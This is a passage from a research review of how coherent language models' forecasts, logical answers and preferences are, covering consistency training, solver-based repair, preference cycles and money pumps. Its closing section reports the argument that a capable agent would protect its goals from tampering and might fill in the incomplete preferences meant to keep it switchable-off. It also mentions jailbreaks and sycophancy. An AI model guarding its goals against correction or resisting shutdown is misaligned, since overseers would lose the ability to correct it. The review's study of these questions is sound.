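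The measure is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It is also the smallest margin within which every forecast can be adjusted to make them consistent with one another. For the delivery forecasts it is 0.075, because lowering each by 7.5 percentage points makes them add up to 100%. The models' averages ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were usually more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

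GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation between runs could not explain most of its contradictions, and averaging the runs removed few of them. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than averaging. Adding that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning increased the contradictions, and asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt almost eliminated them.

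This result may reconcile the two studies, since a model can understand how events are related and still fail to apply that knowledge when questions about them arrive separately. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to collect related questions before answering any of them. A shopkeeping agent can do that with a week's sales forecasts, but not with questions that customers ask months apart. Andrews and Sarkar tested the remedy on only one model and one kind of forecast.

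### Deciding which forecast to change

The reasons behind two conflicting forecasts may show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other because anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but makes the first forecast less accurate if 40% was right.

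They therefore trained a small model that takes a group of related forecasts, made by GPT-5.1 with web search, and the reasoning behind each. They rewarded it for accuracy, for agreement within the group and for staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares it with other methods by the change in the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) and in the size of two kinds of contradiction.

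| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 100% | Probabilities in an impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The model in the last row, which is the closest to ordinary self-correction, removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy most, although it left some contradictions. Its advantage depended heavily on the written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%.

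The small model had learned from questions with known outcomes, so Yuan and colleagues do not show that a forecaster can become more accurate by seeking agreement alone. There is better evidence that training for accuracy makes forecasts more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on real outcomes reduced contradictions between forecasts, even though nobody had trained the model for consistency.

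### Repair with a logic solver

Many contradictions involve plain statements instead of probabilities. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models case files, such as a set of meetings and the rules for booking rooms, and asked roughly five related questions about each file. Each question presented a statement, and the model had to say whether it followed from the file, contradicted it, or was left open ("unknown").

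Their method combines the model with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once:

1. The model answers a question and translates its answer into a logical formula, called a commitment. An answer of "unknown" adds no commitment.
2. The solver tests whether the new commitment can be true together with the case file and the earlier commitments.
3. If not, the solver picks out a group of commitments that conflict.
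4. The model sees this group and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment, or retract an earlier one.
5. The solver tests the repair. If several pass, the program prefers the one that retracts the fewest earlier commitments.

In one example, the model first answers that two meetings can overlap, and later that every overlap stays within the room's capacity, although this one would exceed it. The solver finds the conflict, and the model changes its first answer to "unknown". The model supplies the answers, the translations and the proposed repairs. The solver detects the fault and decides whether a repair is acceptable, which are the two steps where models revising alone most often fail.

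The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Sets without a contradiction | Right answers | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 60% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 88% | 82% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

Voting produced the most correct answers but left contradictions in 37% of the sets, because it settles each question separately. The solver removed most of the contradictions with less compute. In another comparison, Salla and colleagues report a lower starting accuracy for the same model (68% instead of 80%) without explaining the difference, but consistency improved by a similar amount.

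Checking answers with the solver reduced contradictions more than showing the model the conflict did. On average across five models, 52% of answer sets were free of contradictions without the solver. This rose to 84% when the program replaced a conflicting answer with "unknown", to 88% when the model tried again without seeing the conflict, and to 91% when it tried again after seeing it. A model could avoid every contradiction by answering "unknown" to everything, but the share of such answers stayed between 16% and 19% in the two models for which it was reported.

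A solver can also work out the right answers directly once the case file is in logical form, an advantage that an agent in a shop would lack. The researchers used solvers this way to check their answer key. Claudius's promise to abolish discount codes would conflict with its later offers of them in any logic, but someone would first have to recognise both messages as commitments and translate them into logical form. Even with these tidy case files, about 7% of the translations in a sample were wrong.

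### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model to contradict itself less often, rather than repairing contradictions as they arise. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore irrelevant changes to a prompt. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added a misleading cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to still give the recorded answer. In a second version, they trained the model to keep its internal activity the same when the cue was present.

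Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount. The first also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help from a model) from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then refused more harmless requests too. The trained model doesn't review anything when it answers, so the training improves consistency without reflection.

The method copies whatever the model did on the plain prompt, good or bad, so Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by training only on prompts that the model had handled safely. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which such training worsened a model's existing bad behaviour.

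Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used agreement to choose the answers themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a large set of claims and searches for the true-or-false labels with the highest value of

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the total. The search starts from a few random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradiction this causes, and usually keeps the change only if the total rises. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could score well by labeling every answer true, because identical labels are very easy to predict. The penalty discourages this when answers conflict, such as two different answers to the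 same sum.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had chosen. The trained model judged mathematical solutions and spotted common misconceptions as well as a model trained on the correct labels. It was better than a model trained on paid workers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless.

### Why agreement can improve accuracy

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They use "coherence" in a different sense from the rules of probability. For them, the coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

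χ = log₂ P(*a₁*) + log₂ P(*a₂* given *a₁*) + … + log₂ P(*aₙ* given all earlier answers)

In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%, but the probability that a person uses both is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise has a probability of 30% on burgers, 30% on fries, and 30% on both, because people who use it on one also use it on the other. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent pair of predictions, even though mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more likely individually.

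The model searches for coherent answers by repeatedly picking one question and answering it again, given its current answers to the others. This is a form of intrinsic self-correction in which the model revises each answer to fit the rest instead of looking for faults in it.

The formal results assume that *N* of the questions have known answers. The method chooses the set of answers that does best on those questions after subtracting a penalty for low coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy over all the questions is then at least

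1 − √((2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*), where *G* = −2χ* + log₂ *e*

and χ* is the coherence of the true answers. Suppose there are 10,000 known answers and δ is 5%. If χ* is −100, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80%. If χ* is −1,000, because the model finds the truth less plausible, the guarantee drops to about 37%. With only 100 known answers, there is no guarantee in either case.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy in unlucky cases. This limit is highest when the model supplying the probabilities matches the process that generates the true answers as closely as possible. They conclude that a model trained on a vast amount of text is the best available choice. They also point out that the model with the highest limit may not be the most accurate in ordinary cases, and they didn't compare their method with its rivals.

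Making a model's answers more coherent should make them more accurate if the model already gives the truth a fairly high probability and known answers anchor the search for coherent answers. In practice, the search often uses no known answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that the model's training data can take their place, but this part of the theory is a conjecture.

Their experiment also shows that accuracy can fall if revision continues too long. A one-billion-parameter Llama model revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems for 40 rounds, and average accuracy over 100 repetitions rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each repetition averaged 45.9% and tended to come about halfway through. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 rounds inflates the score. A developer without the right answers also would not know when to stop. In earlier trials the answers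 sometimes settled into a coherent but inaccurate set, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original prompt.

### When the answers agree and are wrong

Related answers, like repeated runs, can be consistent and still wrong. Wen and colleagues asked people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels were perfectly consistent with one another, but only 60% of them were right on the test questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. Labels from internal coherence maximization led to 80% accuracy.

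Their method failed when the right answer depended on a feature that nothing in the task pointed to. They built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. The method did no better than chance. The model could still produce labels that were consistent with one another, but they reflected its own standard for a good poem.

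The solver experiment contains similar errors. With repair, 15% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were wrong, but only 6% of the sets contained a contradiction. If the sets were of similar size, at least 9% of all answers were errors in sets without a contradiction, even if every answer in the contradictory sets was wrong. The solver also checks answers against the case file, so it would catch a claim that the file rules out. The remaining errors should mostly be claims that the file leaves open, or answers of "unknown" where the file determines the answer.

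Qiu and colleagues argue that falsehoods are harder to sustain across more related answers. They had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A very small model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it judged them directly, but the honest solutions in a group predicted one another better. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 had not tried to make its misleading solutions fit together, and a writer who knew about the test could do so.

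Whether agreement between answers is evidence that they are right also depends on how it came about. If an agent answers related questions separately and its mistakes are independent, agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, as in a majority vote. Once a developer has trained or repaired the answers to agree, they will agree whether or not they are right. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

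Suppose an agent that runs a shop applies a sales tax of 8% when the correct rate is 6%. Its price list, receipts and estimate of the tax it owes all use 8%, so each seems to confirm the others. Only a note from its accountant gives the correct rate. A repair that changes as few statements as possible would delete the note.

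## Inconsistent preferences and values

Nobody can look up which of three suppliers an agent ought to prefer, so researchers judge preferences mainly by whether they are consistent with one another. The basic requirement is transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

### How a preference cycle costs money

Suppose a shopkeeping agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $10 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with a contract from C. A broker charges it $10 to switch to B, another $10 to switch from B to A, and another $10 to switch from A back to C. The agent preferred each new supplier to the last, but it ends up with its original contract and $30 less, and the broker can make the same offers again.

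Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a trading partner could use one to take money from the person an agent works for.

The money pump works on an agent that judges each swap separately. An agent that remembered the first two swaps could refuse the third, but it would then keep A while preferring C, so it would no longer be acting on all three preferences. An agent that begins each negotiation with no record of the last one can't protect itself even in this way.

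If an agent can compare every pair of options and its preferences are transitive, someone can give each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists call this assignment of numbers a utility function. It summarises the agent's choices, but it doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything or that its ranking is good. Preferences can also look transitive by chance. Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight patterns of answers, and only two of them are cycles, so an agent that answered at random would avoid a cycle 75% of the time.

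### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Much of the recent research responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and found that a utility function described the choices well. Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences, though nobody had deliberately trained them for coherence.

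A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. In another experiment, each model chose one work task from each of 720 pairs and began it. The tasks came from various occupations.

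The researchers then estimated how often three randomly chosen items formed a cycle. On the questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. This agrees with *Utility Engineering*, but part of the trend is due to position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation on the questions was −0.60, and a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was not significant either.

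Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a preference cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That choice is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with money, since a broker can choose the order in which to present the options. But these results don't show whether capable models have more coherent preferences or are just less affected by the order of the options.

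The models also had some preferences that a developer would not want. All 20 tended to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome. An agent could be perfectly consistent in avoiding such questions, so removing cycles from its choices would not make it more willing to answer them.

The most capable models also did best in a test from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for using the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose the smaller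 sum at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed when the deadlines were longer.

### Whether preference cycles are random

An agent with a consistent ranking will occasionally show a cycle if it sometimes picks the wrong option by accident. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such accidents could explain the cycles in seven openly available models. The models repeatedly compared 50 items on each of four subjects: jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and the people a runaway car should hit.

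Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and its errors are independent, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in that ranking than either other pair. In nearly all combinations of model and subject, the models broke this rule by more than random error could explain. They still broke it when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

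Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and answer from a different one each time. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

| Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

If a language model answers from several different rankings of A, B and C, most of its answers can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with the model's rankings in place of voters. Averaging over more answers would remove random errors, but it would only make this cycle more certain. A model that reflected on the cycle would have to choose between its rankings.

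In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and often better. But mixtures can't fully explain why choices broke the rule, because this also happened in eight of the 28 combinations of model and subject where the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking. The rankings may also reflect confusion more than competing values. For example, one version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

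Two months later, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) reported results that fit the mixture explanation less well. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care for others, giving 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples of differing severity and presented each in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models. With the models' reasoning turned off, they could read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from samples.

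In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer in every pair. Random answers would produce such a ranking in about 0.24% of sets. The model gave every answer in the ranking a probability of at least 90% in just eight sets. A mixture of rankings could account for only 13 sets.

Wasson and colleagues' mixture test is stricter than Chawla and colleagues'. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C but is evenly split between A and C. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The choices would therefore fail Wasson and colleagues' test. Chawla and colleagues' mixture allows for a share of random choices, so it could come closer to fitting them.

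In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two violations changed the model's ranking or the cycles in it. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. Position bias can also produce a ranking without cycles. A model that always picks the first option will appear to rank A, B, C if the pairs are A and B, A and C, and B and C, but C, B, A if each pair is reversed.

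Averaging hid these differences. When the researchers combined all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, with physical harm as the most serious violation and disloyalty as the least. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. A utility function fitted to averaged answers can therefore describe preferences that the model doesn't show in any single set.

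### A ladder of better and worse outcomes

A utility function may fit the choices a model has already made without predicting new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested prediction using the principle that if a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first to the other.

They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. The result was a ladder with seven steps. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from a collapse of the economy to a brief slowdown. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked all 146. The researchers kept the 100 that passed three tests:

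- GPT-5.5 chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time.
- When it argued for and against each step being a clear improvement, it did not find strong evidence of a fault in the ladder.
- It put the seven steps in the right order after the researchers had shuffled them.

Each model then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten with the step first and ten with the statement first. This gave 4,200 choices per ladder and 420,000 per model.

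For one ladder and one outside statement, this gives seven win rates, *p*₁ to *p*₇, where *p*₁ is how often the model picked the worst step over the statement and *p*₇ how often it picked the best. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of these curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth rate falls to 48%, the whole curve fails, because the model picks the fifth step less often than the fourth even though the fifth is better. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves.

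On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model with a failed curve usually picks the fifth step over the fourth, for example, but picks the fifth less often than the fourth when each is compared with the same outside statement.

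The scores did not rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%, and Nano, the smallest of the three, 25.3%. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model from another company, scored 58.2%. The effect of size is hard to isolate, however, because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that *Utility Engineering* overstated how coherent models are.

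The measure is strict, because a curve has six upward steps and fails if it dips even slightly at one of them. If dips occurred independently, about an 8% chance of a dip at each step would produce the average score. Less strict measures gave better results, with a statistically significant upward trend in 77% of curves. Most models evidently responded to improvements in the outcome, but not reliably at every step.

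### What reasoning changed

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning enabled. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage with a significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off → on | Upward trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 → 58.2 | 86.1 → 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 → 74.3 | 82.3 → 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.2 → 66.3 |
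| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 80.1 | 63.5 → 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 → 74.0 | 89.6 → 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 75.8 |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, by far the most in the GPT-5.4 family. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 without it. GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out an order the model already has rather than creating one. They argue that if reasoning created the order, it should help most where the model is least coherent, but it seemed to help least there. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species but only from 7% to 10% on those about religion.

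This comparison uses very little data. Only one ladder was about religion, and it produced 30 curves per model, so the rise from 7% to 10% is a difference of one curve. Personal freedom, another subject on which reasoning helped little, had three ladders, and life and species had four.

Nano was the least coherent of the six models and gained the most from reasoning, 32.9 points. By the researchers' own argument, this would suggest that reasoning did create some order, which goes against the inference. But Nano also had the most room to improve. Reasoning removed 44% of the failures in both Nano and Mini, and 29% in GPT-5.4, so Nano did not stand out by this measure.

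The direct comparisons support the inference better. Even without reasoning, Nano chose the better of two steps 95.8% of the time, so it could already rank them, but it failed to apply that ranking when it compared each step with an outside statement. Similarly, the contradictions in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts almost disappeared when all the related questions were in one prompt. But ranking a mild recession above a severe one does not determine how either compares with something like a gain in personal freedom, and the experiment can't show whether Nano had a stable preference on that before it began to reason.

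Part of the improvement may also come from flatter curves. If the model prefers the outside statement to all seven steps, the win rate stays at zero and never falls, so the curve passes. Such a preference is coherent, but it is an easy way to pass. In all six models, fewer curves trended upward with reasoning on, which would happen if reasoning made more of the choices one-sided.

A model that always picked the first option would also pass, because each step came first in half of the trials, so every step's win rate would stay at 50%. This behavior was probably uncommon, since Ajayi and colleagues found that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. Still, the measure can't detect this kind of position bias, and other evidence suggests that reasoning can make position bias worse.

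### When reasoning strengthens position bias

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The models answered without reasoning first. After the researchers combined the two orders of each pair to cancel out position bias, the choices were nearly transitive. The share of consistent triples ranged from 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for several other models.

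For the seven openly available models, Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decided the choice, meaning the model picked the same position after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive. Position bias therefore matters most when an agent's own preference is weak.

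They then asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows the estimated position bias, which is added to the log-odds of picking the first option. The figures in brackets are this bias divided by the weight the model gave to expected return, which is roughly how many percentage points of extra return the favoured position was worth.

| Model | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
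|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (4.5 points) | 2.63 (14.4 points) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (2.9 points) | 2.13 (8.2 points) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 (3.9 points) | 1.52 (6.4 points) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 (1.0 points) | −1.14 (1.9 points) |

Reasoning increased the bias towards the first option in three models, and in Qwen3 8B it turned that bias into a larger one towards the second. It also made the models more sensitive to return, but the bias grew faster than this sensitivity in every case. Llama came to give the first position almost as much weight as the difference between the worst return on offer (2%) and the best (18%).

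Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify an initial leaning instead of correcting it. Their result is compatible with the gains on the ladders, because the ladder test gave equal weight to both orders, which hides position bias. The largest gains on that test also came from models trained to reason at length, whereas Buchanan and Foster used small models and a prompt.

Reasoning can also change a preference unpredictably. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model favour early rewards more strongly and an eight-billion-parameter model favour them less.

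Training gave a more reliable result. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to value a portfolio at

*V* = μ − β*R*,

where μ is the expected return, *R* is the average squared return, which grows with risk, and β sets how much the model dislikes risk. They set β to 0.0045 in one version, and the trained model's choices between pairs of portfolios it had not seen implied a value of 0.0046. Position bias nearly disappeared as well. On a scale where 1 means that a model treats two identical portfolios equally, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.99. The model did not reach these preferences by reflecting on its own choices, though. The researchers chose the preferences and trained the model to act on them.

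### Showing a model its own cycle

If reflection makes preferences coherent, a model that learns of a cycle in its choices should prefer to remove it. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested this with Dominion, a deck-building card game, to find out whether an AI system would abandon some of its goals after examining them.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare every pair of cards in 50 random sets of six and say which card they would rather have in a given state of the game. They searched the answers for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then showed the model each cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. They worded the question in six ways, half asking whether to keep the cycle and half whether to remove it, so that a habit of saying yes could not explain the answers.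 GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 and always chose to remove them, whatever the wording, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept its cycles.

GPT-4 always chose the better card when one was strictly better than the other, and GPT-3.5 made mistakes on only one of four such pairs. Lucassen and colleagues therefore attribute the cycles more to the models' preferences than to ignorance of the game. They see GPT-4's answers as a sign that more capable models will more readily give up unstable preferences once they consider them. But GPT-4 may have learned from its training text that preference cycles are irrational, in which case it could give the approved answer without tending to act on it.

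It is much easier for an agent to agree to remove a cycle from its preferences than to remove it. Reversing any one choice in a three-way cycle makes those three choices consistent, so the cycle alone does not show which one to reverse. Which one the agent reverses matters because the result must also fit its other preferences. Suppose the shopkeeping agent, which prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, also prefers both B and C to a fourth supplier, D, and D to A. Reversing its choice between A and B gives the ranking B, C, D, A. Reversing its choice between C and A instead creates a new cycle, in which it prefers A to C, C to D, and D to A.

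Lucassen and colleagues measured only whether the model would agree to revise its preferences. They did not retest the same pairs of cards to see whether its later choices followed the revision. Without a record of the agreement, a new session would start from the same preferences as before. Claudius's revised position on discount codes did not last either.

Some experiments have tested how models respond when shown a contradiction, though between statements rather than preferences. Salla and colleagues, for example, used a solver to test each repair a model proposed. A program can check preferences for cycles just as easily, but this check doesn't show whether the agent has kept the preferences its owner would want.

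To test preferences in a similar way, researchers could let the model decide which choice to reverse, then repeat all the comparisons in new sessions, with different wording and the options in both orders. Including a note of the revision in only some sessions would show whether any change depended on the note. A comparison group would answer the same questions again without being shown its cycles, since some cycles disappear by chance when a model answers twice. The researchers could also offer the agent the three swaps from the money pump to see whether it still paid to end up where it began.

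## Whether an agent that examines its goals would make them coherent

GPT-4 agreed to remove every preference cycle that Lucassen and colleagues showed it, but the researchers had to find the cycles and ask. According to an older argument in AI safety, a sufficiently capable agent would look for conflicts in its goals and remove them without being asked. If that is right, the inconsistencies of today's agents are temporary, and the important question is which goals the agents will keep.

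### The self-repair argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the edited transcript of a talk from March 2008, gave an early version of the argument. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls a version inspired by Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky surprisingly simple. It has four premises:

1. Inconsistent goals cost an agent something that it values.
2. A capable agent notices the cost and what causes it.
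3. It can change itself to remove the inconsistency.
4. By its own standards, the change is worth making.

The conclusion is that the agent will come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, that is, as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on faults like this that somebody is already exploiting. An AI system that examines its own structure can look for all its possible weaknesses, and Omohundro expects it to have an incentive to remove every one if this doesn't use too many resources.

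He also expects the system to protect its goals once it has made them clear. An agent that loves books and lets someone tamper with its goals might end up burning books, which would be terrible by its present standards. In some cases, though, an agent might change its own goals. For example, it might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to its opponents, because a credible threat can deter an attack.

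### Whether inconsistency costs the agent anything

Supporters of the argument often appeal to mathematical theorems. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four conditions. One is transitivity, and another is completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or considers them equally good.

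In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that the argument needs a theorem showing that an agent without coherent preferences is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another one available to it. None of the theorems people cite shows this; they describe what coherent preferences look like. A critic replied in the discussion of the paper that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the most famous one, don't always hold. Thornley answered that he was using earlier authors' own definition of a coherence theorem.

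Each kind of inconsistency has to be shown separately to harm the agent. The money pump argument does this for preference cycles. Even when an inconsistency is harmful, the agent may not correct it. *AI prediction case study 5* accepts that inconsistent agents can be exploited, but points out that the theorem it discusses does not directly imply that they will be driven to become rational.

A more basic objection is that an agent with a preference cycle may not consider itself worse off after losing money. The shopkeeping agent in the money pump lost $30, but it also changed suppliers three times and considered each change worth more than $10. Someone who compares only the start with the end will conclude that the agent should reform its preferences, but they could conclude that it did well if they counted the three improvements.

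The agent presumably also prefers the original contract plus $30 to the contract alone. That preference conflicts with the other three, and logic alone doesn't determine whether the agent should revise it or one of the others. The self-repair argument works only if the agent cares more about where it ends up than about the individual swaps. People usually do, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text recommending it, so the assumption is plausible for them. But it is an assumption about the agent's values, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

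The cost also depends on what the preferences are about. An agent that enjoys changing suppliers gets something it wants each time it pays to switch. An agent that changes its mind between swaps may have had coherent preferences at every moment. An observer therefore needs some idea of what an agent wants before calling its behaviour incoherent.

### Agents that leave some choices open

The money pump doesn't work as well on incomplete preferences. Suppose a shopkeeping agent can't rank a cheap supplier against a reliable one, and still can't when the cheap one offers a $10 discount. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it considered the two suppliers equally good, the discount would make it prefer the cheap one.

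This agent could still lose money. It might give up the cheap supplier with the discount for the reliable one, then give up the reliable one for the cheap supplier without the discount. It had no preference against either swap, but it is now $10 worse off. It can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. To follow this rule, it needs a record of its past choices but doesn't need to change its preferences.

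In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones, or modify itself to have them, and do strictly better even by its original preferences. Their example is an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Wentworth had previously thought there was nothing wrong with this behavior.

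An example shows how this could work. Suppose the shopkeeping agent cares about cost and speed but has no exchange rate between them, so it refuses any change that makes either one worse. It receives two offers on separate orders:

| Offer | Cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| First order | $50 less | 1 day later |
| Second order | $20 more | 3 days sooner |
| Both together | $30 less | 2 days sooner in total |

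The agent refuses each offer when it considers them separately, although accepting both would save money and time. If it had committed in advance to a price of, say, $20 for a day's delay, it would have accepted both. Any price between about $6.67 and $50 would have had the same effect, so the agent has a reason to adopt a price in that range but no reason to choose one over another.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the claim that incomplete preferences lead an agent to a strictly worse strategy. In the example, an agent that considers the two orders together can tell from its existing preferences that accepting both is better than refusing both. The pressure to complete its preferences is therefore strongest when it has to judge each order separately, as a language-model agent does if the orders arrive in different sessions and it keeps no notes.

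This dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that let people switch them off. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent might use reasoning to fill the gaps in its preferences that made it safe.

### Whether the agent notices and can change itself

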